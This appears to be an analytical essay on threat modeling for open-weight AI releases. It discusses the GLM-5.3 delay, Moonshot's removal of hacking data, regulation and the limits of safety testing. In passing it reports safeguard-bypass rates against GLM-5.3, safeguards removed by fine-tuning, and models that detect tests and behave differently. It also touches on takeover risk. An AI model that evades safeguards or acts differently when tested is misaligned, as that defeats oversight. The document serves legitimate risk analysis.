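| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if others modify the model for harm | Publish the weights, with documentation and monitoring through available channels |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and hosting platforms reduce it | Restrict or stage access, for example to vetted researchers or through an API |
| Red | The model crosses a "red line" for unacceptable harm in a particular field | Suspend or postpone release and reassess |

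The red lines come from a companion framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Lab. If a developer finds out after publishing a model that it belongs in the red zone, the developer has to rely on hosting platforms, defenders and others to act.

Open models differ most from closed ones in the yellow zone. The developer of a closed model can restrict access for as long as necessary, but the developer of an open model can do so only until the weights are published. Tse and colleagues include staged release among the yellow-zone options, but a staged release that ends with public weights is safe only if, in the meantime, testing has shown that the risk is lower than the developer feared or defenders have fixed the flaws that the model could exploit.

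Tse and colleagues also base the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models. A model that exceeds them needs the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while one far below them needs only light checks. This saves effort, but it works only if the closed models are an acceptable baseline.

The framework names four dimensions to consider but gives no formula for combining them, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. Z.ai, one of the organisations behind the framework, also publishes open models, so it helped write standards for its own releases.

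### GLM-5.3: a two-week delay

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that it needed two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. During that time, selected security partners could use the model in controlled environments. Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai published the weights on 28 August.

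Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, told Reuters that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had previously cited safety as a public reason for delaying open weights (reported in eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Concordia AI later cited the release in its joint framework with Z.ai as an example of choosing between release options.

#### What the scores showed

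Z.ai acknowledges in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities, but its ability to exploit them grew even more. Scores rose from 77.2% for GLM-5.2 to 84.5% for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, and from 24.4% to 54.4% on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning a flaw into a working attack.

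These scores can help answer OpenAI's second question, whether the release would significantly advance open models. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench in Z.ai's tests, close to the 32% that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had independently measured. GLM-5.3 was far ahead of K3 but behind two leading closed models, which scored 78.0% and 76.5%. OpenAI could say that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the open frontier in biology, but on this evidence Z.ai could not have said the same about GLM-5.3 in exploitation.

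Z.ai argued instead that the model would help defenders. It said its models had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, and it offered to scan other projects for their maintainers. Axios reported that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a break-in after safeguards prevented American models from helping.

#### Was there a threat model?

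The model card gives benchmark scores and explains how Z.ai ran the tests, but it contains no threat model. It doesn't describe who might use GLM-5.3 for an attack, what they could already do with other models, or which defences would stop them. Without that information, readers can't judge whether two weeks was long enough.

Two weeks is enough time to test a model but probably not enough to fix the software flaws it finds, because open-source maintainers have fallen so far behind. Z.ai also accepted that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

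Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against protected Claude models. This criticism is relevant to the model as a hosted service but matters less for the published weights, because a determined attacker could train even strong safeguards away.

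Z.ai also released a smaller model, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a permissive licence. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Flash's weights were public while the main model's were not yet released. If Flash shares much of the larger model's hacking ability, the delay gave defenders less of a head start than it appeared to.

The same article compares Z.ai's temporary restriction with OpenAI's and Anthropic's requirement that organisations register before using their most capable models for hacking. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded to the launch by warning that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". OpenAI competes with Z.ai, but the warning is consistent with OpenAI's reasons for releasing gpt-oss, one of which was that the model did not reach that level.

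### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing hacking material

Moonshot, which announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, tried to make the model less capable of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities instead of delaying its release. According to the company's explanation, summarised in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model steadily got better at both as training increased. Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed the material and the tasks from the version it planned to publish and kept ordinary programming tasks.

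Moonshot then measured the effect, which developers rarely do in public. Its internal test asks a model to turn recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel into working attacks. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives these scores:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
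| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal reduced the model's gain over K3 from 57.2 percentage points to 47.7, so about five-sixths of the gain remained. Much of the model's hacking skill presumably comes from its general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep.

The cut put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's open model on this test, where it would otherwise have been ahead. By the reasoning OpenAI used for gpt-oss, K3.1 Pro therefore added little to what attackers could already download. The comparison comes from a single test that Moonshot designed and ran.

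#### A principle without an attacker

Moonshot says open weights should not extend the absolute frontier of hacking ability. According to Maier, the company says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that capability should spread gradually and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

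This rule is about marginal risk, but it is not a threat model because it compares models with one another without identifying an attacker, a target or the defences in place. It also treats closed models as part of what attackers already have, which is only partly true because companies can monitor how customers use those models.

The release's safety also depends on whether the removal lasts. OpenAI retrained gpt-oss for hacking as a test, but Maier's account includes no such test by Moonshot of its published model. Tse and colleagues would judge K3.1 Pro by what a well-resourced actor could get from it. Moonshot's unpublished version shows that this base model can reach at least 90.5% with the right training, so 90.5% is a better starting point than 81% for estimating the worst case. However, the model has nearly three trillion parameters, so few attackers could afford to repeat the training.

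Other evidence on removing training data is mixed. Tse and colleagues call it one of the most durable defences, citing studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful fine-tuning much better than models patched after training. They add that a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or through a search tool. OpenAI filtered hazardous biology material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as a similar OpenAI model without that reduction. Halving the datasets may be too little, since a model can learn a fact from the examples that remain.

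### Other releases

Each company still decides for itself whether to publish a threat model. According to *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), before gpt-oss, Meta had released its most advanced open models of 2025 without a public assessment under its own safety framework. The framework at that time did not promise one. Meta did publish ratings for Muse Glimmer in 2026, although it based some of them on a different model.

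DeepSeek, whose V4.1-Flash beat the reduced K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test, has published little about the attackers it considers. Moonshot's restraint therefore achieved less than it would have if DeepSeek had shown the same restraint. Özcan and colleagues had described this problem a year earlier, noting that one company can judge a model too dangerous to release openly while another freely publishes a similar one after minimal evaluation. They propose common standards under which developers would release a model openly only after showing that they can manage its risks.

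### What governments ask of developers

The European Union has the most detailed requirements. Its AI Act applies to general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, completed in July 2025, helps developers comply. Under these rules, the developer of an open model that poses "systemic risk" must evaluate it, test it against simulated attackers, protect it against cyberattack, and track and report serious incidents. Özcan and colleagues explain that, because open models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation, and warnings to the people who will build on the model.

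The code also calls for risk modeling, so it comes closer to requiring a threat model than the other measures described here. But the lack of agreement on good methods leaves developers considerable freedom. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss would meet this provision, and a much thinner analysis might too.

The EU rules also treat someone who significantly changes a model's capabilities or systemic risk as its "provider", with a provider's duties. This could make a company hesitate to sell a version without safeguards, but it would do little to deter criminals, who are unlikely to report their changes.

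China's rules for generative AI services, in force since 2023, cover both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the rules deal mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights, and pay less attention to testing for unexpected abilities. Later guidance from China's national cybersecurity standards committee goes further. According to Tse and colleagues, it calls on developers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, explain the risks to people who download a model, and specify prohibited uses. Such prohibitions are hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Chinese military researchers used Meta's open models despite a ban in the licence.

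Britain had no specific rules for open weights when Özcan and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Its main contribution has been testing by AISI.

#### Monitoring in the United States

In its 2024 review, NTIA recommended that the US government not restrict open weights for now, but collect evidence about the risks, compare it with agreed warning signs, and act if the risks became too great. This amounted to a threat model that officials would keep updating, since an assessment of one release can go out of date when attackers or defences change.

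President Biden required the review in an executive order that President Trump rescinded in January 2025. Özcan and colleagues found that by July, the United States had voluntary guidelines but no enforceable rules for developing or releasing open models, and that the White House increasingly wanted the country to lead in open-weight AI.

Some of the monitoring has continued in another form. CAISI tests the hacking abilities of Chinese open models and publishes the results, which supplies part of the evidence that NTIA wanted. The results have not always come in time to inform a release. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) appeared on 8 July. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 followed on 17 September, almost three weeks after Z.ai published the weights. Defenders can still use late results to decide what to protect first, but developers need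 them before deciding whether to publish.

NTIA's plan also depended on the government being willing to act on what it found. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, Axios reported that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models as they became nearly as capable as closed ones.

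## Where the methods fit general-purpose models poorly

A government that required a threat model before every open release would have to decide how much it can prove. Security engineers developed most of these methods for systems that a team can sketch in full on a whiteboard, such as Shostack's sign-up page. Nobody can fully map what people might do with a model they can download and change.

### The bounded-system argument

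The main argument against relying on these methods has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Threat modeling finds threats by examining a bounded system, one with known assets, uses and interfaces.
2. An open-weight general-purpose model has no fixed use, setting or final form.
3. Therefore, nobody can show that a list of its threats is complete.

The first premise describes ordinary practice well. With the sign-up page, engineers can ask how someone might attack each connection in the sketch, and a colleague can check that they skipped none. They may still miss an attack, as Schneier warned about attack trees. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) argue in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* that engineers use models because real systems are too complex to describe fully. A good threat model states what a system does not protect against. A bank might say that its app offers no protection once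 a thief has the customer's unlocked phone. A boundary makes omissions easier to find and state, but it doesn't guarantee a complete list of attacks.

The second premise is partly wrong, because the published file is fixed and a developer can test it. What people will do with the file is open-ended. European lawmakers faced the same difficulty. According to Aspen Digital's *Lineage Entries*, the European Commission organised its 2021 proposal for an AI Act around each system's intended purpose. When ChatGPT became popular in late 2022, lawmakers had to fit a technology with many shifting purposes into that framework.

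Some researchers have tried to restore a boundary. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (2025) limits its threat model to the model file and brief tests of the running model, leaving out tools, agents and most of the setting. It acknowledges that this makes the work easier to verify but "under-approximates end-to-end risk". Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward comprehensive risk assessments*, proposes defining an "operational design domain" for AI systems. The term comes from automated driving, where it means the conditions in which a car is designed to drive itself. A hospital could define and enforce such conditions for its own use of a model, but the publisher of the weights could define them without being able to make anyone else keep to them.

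*Threat Modeling for AI* (Elsaid, 2025) starts from assets instead of uses, identifying eight basic types of AI asset and the ways an attacker could affect each. This helps a company protect its own AI system, but misuse threatens other people's assets, and the developer has no inventory of those.

The conclusion holds, but it means only that a developer who finds no serious threat cannot infer that none exists. That inference is especially risky if the developer cannot withdraw the model later. The argument does not show that any particular list of threats is incomplete, and a developer can still learn a great deal about the threats on the list.

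### Starting from harmful outcomes

Meta starts from harmful outcomes, which avoids the need to list every use of a model. There are far fewer ways to cause mass casualties or enormous financial losses than there are uses for a model, and those ways change more slowly than models do.

Threat modeling that starts from a list of outcomes is still open-ended, because each outcome can come about by many routes. Meta's framework gives one scenario for each of its three cyber outcomes. Testers look for the abilities those scenarios require, so a model could do poorly on the tests and still help someone reach the same outcome by another route. Meta also says it may have to add outcomes in entirely new areas of risk. The analysis excludes smaller harms, such as sexual images made without consent.

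Meta deals with the problem of many routes differently when it considers loss of control of AI systems. It thinks many of the possible harms are unforeseeable, so it looks for control mechanisms that many of the routes would have to defeat, rather than trying to list the harms. It currently concentrates on people's ability to understand a system before deployment and to oversee it in operation. If every route has to defeat one of a few mechanisms, an analyst can protect those mechanisms without knowing every route.

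Bottleneck analysis applies similar reasoning to misuse, where the gate might be a DNA supplier that screens its orders. The argument works only while the gate is effective, and it doesn't work for harms that have no such gate, such as fake sexual images made on a laptop.

### Threats nobody has listed

Kapoor and colleagues concede that their framework can miss "unknown unknowns", risks that nobody has yet thought of, and Meta concedes the same about its own. The usual remedy is to keep looking for new risks, but most of the information this produces arrives after release. Meta plans to learn of them from sources including user feedback, serious incidents and near misses. Tse and colleagues add that a community of people studying an open model may identify threats that a single company would overlook.

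Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), who also co-wrote the six-step framework, argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that red teams should stop asking whether a model can be misused, because the answer is always yes. They want red teams to identify the new abilities that the most advanced models give attackers, so that defenders can prepare. Open models now trail closed ones by a few months, so tests of closed models could give early warning about later open releases, though not about abilities that appear first in an open model.

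A developer can also decide in advance how to treat risks it cannot measure. Meta's critical rating covers deployments that would introduce new catastrophic risks "whose likelihood or severity we cannot adequately characterize or bound". This is a sensible rule for risks that somebody has noticed but cannot estimate, though it doesn't help with risks that nobody has noticed.

### Changes after release

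Tse and colleagues list eight ways to alter a published model, including fine-tuning it, compressing it, removing parts of it and merging it with another model. Choosing which of the eight to use gives 2⁸ − 1 = 255 possible combinations, and each method also has its own settings. Fine-tuning, for example, varies with the examples, the number of training steps and the size of each adjustment.

Casper and colleagues conclude that testing every possible attack would take a prohibitive amount of computing. Researchers don't yet know which attacks are redundant, but an attacker needs only one that works. Even when a model resists thousands of steps of fine-tuning, running those steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars.

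A person can also extend what a model can do without changing its weights. Casper and colleagues describe a 2025 study of a model that had little knowledge of biological threats because its developers had filtered its training data. The model could still answer questions about these threats when the researchers gave it a text containing the answers. Attackers could also divide a task among several models, and Meta says it may test for this. The risk depends on the combination of model, documents, software and other models, some of which may not exist when the developer makes its decision.

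Well-meaning users can also add to the risk. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on harmless data sometimes weakens a model's safeguards, so a clinic that adapts a model to its records could accidentally make it less safe. A threat model that lists only attackers would miss this risk.

The best response is to test the worst case instead of every variant, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. If the most dangerous modification leaves a model below the threshold for concern, all the others do too. But testers can only try the modifications they think of. If a model scores 60 on a dangerous task after their best effort, the true worst case is at least 60, but a release decision requires knowing that it is no higher than some acceptable score. Better attacks bring the measured score closer to the true worst case, but they still don't establish an upper limit.

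In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported harmful fine-tuning tests before release. Tse and colleagues recommend new tests whenever a developer makes a material change to the training data, the model's design, its tools or the form of release. This recommendation covers only the developer's own changes, because others who modify a downloaded copy have no reason to report it.

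### The same ability in different hands

Narayanan and Kapoor argue more broadly that, with few exceptions, nobody can tell whether a model is safe without knowing how people will use it. Their first example is a phishing email, which may look just like an ordinary message about a deadline. The harmful part is the web page or attachment it leads to, which the model has no access to. A developer could prevent the misuse only by making the model refuse to write emails.

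They make the same point about biology, where most of an attacker's questions would concern laboratory work in general. Disinformation is even harder to recognise. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research on vaccine hesitancy in which true but misleading posts had 50 times the effect of false ones, so a propagandist could still get useful material from a model that never produced a false statement.

They allow for exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. They put sexual images made without the subject's consent in the same category until a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person consented. A company can still block all sexual images, because that burdens legitimate users much less than blocking all emails.

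An analyst has to study the places where attackers would use a model's outputs, because a list of the model's abilities alone isn't enough to identify the threats. Narayanan and Kapoor think most defenses belong in those places too, for example in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses. They infer that open and closed releases may not differ much in safety.

That inference is weaker than the rest of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument because the company behind a closed model can monitor how it is used. The company can review an account's hundreds of requests and compare them with a real attack, which gives it much of the context the model lacks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves consider this far easier than building safety into the model. Their argument therefore lowers the value of built-in refusals but raises the value of monitoring, and a developer that publishes weights gives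 up both. They noted in 2024 that companies had published little evidence of how well their monitoring worked.

Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some protections belong in the model and others in its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Research on training data supports this. Casper and colleagues report that removing a whole field of science from the data can limit a model durably, while removing toxic language or a narrow scientific topic does not. A model with little knowledge of virology is less useful to an attacker in almost any setting, unless someone supplies the missing information.

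Filtering works only where developers can separate harmful knowledge from useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether this is possible for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro kept most of its gain in hacking ability after the company removed security material, which suggests that the separation is difficult.

When a model has a strong ability of this kind, Meta promises to study how much it would help attackers and defenders, given their actual skills, money and motives. The company will also consider giving defenders access first. The study addresses the right question, but the answer can change after the weights are public.

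### A permanent release and a dated analysis

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that developers can set sensible danger thresholds for current models and those expected soon, but that it is difficult to anticipate which protections would suit much more capable ones. Meta reviews its framework at least once a year, each time considering how people will develop and use models over the next 12 months, but people may still be using published weights long after that.

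The danger from releasing a model can rise or fall over time. A model that finds software flaws becomes less useful to attackers as owners fix those flaws and newer models find the rest. Biological risks could move in either direction. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt expects these risks to grow as scientists design more dangerous viruses and the knowledge becomes public. He also thinks better screening of DNA orders would reduce them and much more advanced biological defences would eventually remove them.

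Even a constant risk adds up over a model's lifetime. Suppose a release adds a 0.5% chance of a disaster each year. The chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − 0.995¹⁰ ≈ 4.9%.

A developer that reported only the yearly figure would mislead readers about what it was deciding. It would be more informative to state how long the model is likely to stay useful to attackers and which assumptions must stay true for that long.

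Developers can also keep updating the analysis after release. Tse and colleagues suggest tracking signs such as abuse of similar closed services, modified versions that people host publicly, and incident warnings shared between organisations. This work comes too late to change the release decision, but it is still worthwhile because an updated threat model can help a hosting company decide what to block and a hospital decide what to prepare for.

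### Small risks over many releases

Tse and colleagues, drawing on the report by Bengio and colleagues, warn that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases even when each looks acceptable on its own. Each developer could truthfully say that its model added little.

However, adding up the increases can exaggerate the danger. When nine equally capable models are already available, a tenth gives attackers almost nothing new. Risk builds up when each model is slightly better, cheaper or easier to run than the last, or when attackers can combine models with different strengths.

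A developer can guard against this by setting an absolute limit, as OpenAI did with its High threshold, in addition to comparing its model with others. Tse and colleagues want developers to review periodically whether the overall trend calls for a different threshold. These measures work for one company's series of models, but the total depends on what every company publishes, and no developer is responsible for tracking releases across the industry.

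### Evidence of danger and evidence of safety

These difficulties affect what a developer can conclude from a reassuring test. Krueger (2026) told a committee of the Canadian House of Commons that existing tests can show danger but not safety, and that he didn't expect any amount of investment to change this in the foreseeable future. He was talking about superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people, and urging governments to slow or pause its development (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #25 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). Zhang extended the point about tests to the release of open weights.

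The extension is reasonable because the underlying logic does not depend on superintelligence. A single successful attack proves that an attack is possible, while a failed one may mean only that the testers lacked time, money or imagination. Statistics can put a number on part of this uncertainty. If n independent attempts all fail, the highest success rate p that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

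(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 300 failures, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, so as many as 100 of 10,000 similar attempts after release might succeed. Even this limit assumes that attackers resemble the testers and use the same tools, which a developer of open weights cannot count on. Tse and colleagues add that the newest models can increasingly detect when they are being tested, so they may behave differently in tests than in use.

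Krueger's contrast is too sharp in two respects. A test can give a false alarm, since a high score on written questions doesn't show that a novice could carry out the work. And when a model falls far short of what an attack requires, repeated failures are good evidence that it would help little. That evidence weakens as models get closer to what an attack requires. Zhang quotes Anthropic's warning in February 2026 that it may soon be "difficult or impossible" to rule out the next level of danger with current methods. Developers of open models, which are a few months behind, can expect the same problem.

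The asymmetry matters more for open weights because a developer can later release a model it withheld but cannot recall one it published. Waiting is therefore valuable when it will produce new evidence or give defenders time to act. Otherwise, or when a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, waiting mainly delays the benefits.

### Checking what developers keep secret

Outsiders could catch some of a developer's mistakes if they could read its threat model, but Meta, for example, withholds the detailed steps of its scenarios. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores companies on their risk models, and one of its assessments quotes wording that matches Meta's. The company in that assessment scores 50% for using and publishing risk models. To improve, it would have to publish the causal pathways, with sensitive details removed, for experts to examine.

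In the assessment, the company is also asked to list the scenarios it considered but did not prioritise. This would help with incomplete lists, because without it a reader who notices a missing threat cannot tell whether the company rejected it for a good reason or never thought of it.

Computer security has a long tradition of distrusting secrecy. Hall and colleagues trace it to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. They accept that hiding a system's design can slow attackers down, but object to relying on it because that creates a false sense of security and keeps outsiders from finding faults. A similar standard would be useful for open releases. The case for publishing a model is weak if it depends on attackers not knowing about a certain scenario.

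That standard applies to the argument for release and doesn't require publishing instructions for an attack. Security researchers handle dangerous details through coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the product's maker and publish it after allowing time for a fix. A developer could treat a scenario involving a software flaw the same way. The procedure suits biological scenarios less well because no company can patch human vulnerability to disease, so the private stage might never end.

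#### Outside reviewers and a public register

Confidential review is a compromise in which independent experts can read the full analysis while the public sees an edited version. Zhang proposes audits modeled on ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. An independent body would first check that a company's safety policy properly describes its assumed attackers. For each new model, the body would then check that the company's tests matched those descriptions.

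The results would go into a public register, with dangerous details removed. The register would show which kinds of attacker nobody had tested for, and officials could use it to track the combined effect of many releases. But such an audit mainly establishes that a company followed its own description, so the reviewers would also need the authority to object that the company had chosen the wrong attackers.

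In a survey of 76 experts reported in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), between 62% and 87% agreed that independent audits before deployment would be effective. Few such audits had taken place, so these figures reflect expert opinion rather than measured results.

Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to involve outsiders, which is that a developer has an incentive not to discover serious risks in its own model. If it builds the most powerful hacking system it can for a test, it may find that the model enables serious attacks it cannot prevent, and it would then have to admit to knowingly releasing such a model. Outsiders have incentives too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that until shortly before they wrote, much of the evidence on language models and biological risk came from groups funded by a few organisations in effective altruism, a philanthropic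 movement.

Publishing the weights lets anyone test the model without the developer's permission, which Meta counts among the benefits of openness. But these tests come too late to inform the decision to release that model.

### Disagreement about the size of the risk

Supporters of these methods can accept most of these criticisms and still consider the methods adequate for the few gravest harms. To judge whether a model would help someone make a known biological weapon, they need to know the main routes, the steps where people fail and the most that a modified model could contribute, but they don't need a complete list of the model's uses. This position is strong for a model that falls well short at several of those steps, but much weaker for one near the threshold, where the conclusion depends on how hard the testers tried.

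Other critics think that threat modeling centred on the model exaggerates the importance of releasing it. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the hard parts of a biological attack were obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the result, rather than finding information. Growing cells now looks easier than they assumed, because many novices in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did it without AI.

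Zhang suspects an error in the opposite direction, since cheap tests may understate what well-funded attackers could do.

Greenblatt guesses that releasing open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, but he doubts that this settles whether to release them. Most of these deaths come from an added chance, somewhat above 0.1% a year, of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. A 0.1% chance of 30 million deaths averages only 30,000 a year, so his total depends on the chance being higher or on some pandemics being worse. He calls the estimate very uncertain because nobody knows how many reasonably competent people would attempt such an attack.

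At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year, and Greenblatt doubts that the ordinary economic benefits of open weights are that large. He still thinks the releases would probably do more good than harm. He puts the chance that AI systems will eventually take control from humanity at roughly 30%, and he thinks open weights reduce that danger by helping independent safety researchers and making the public more aware of what AI can do. He does not try to fully justify the size of this benefit, and he says it would be substantially smaller if companies gave outside researchers better access to closed models.

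A threat model for misuse would not include the consideration that decides the question for Greenblatt. But he declines to campaign for such releases, and he expects to oppose them once models can speed up progress in AI research by about half or copy themselves and survive without human help. He also says it would be unacceptable for a company to publish a model without seriously testing whether it could help someone make a biological weapon.
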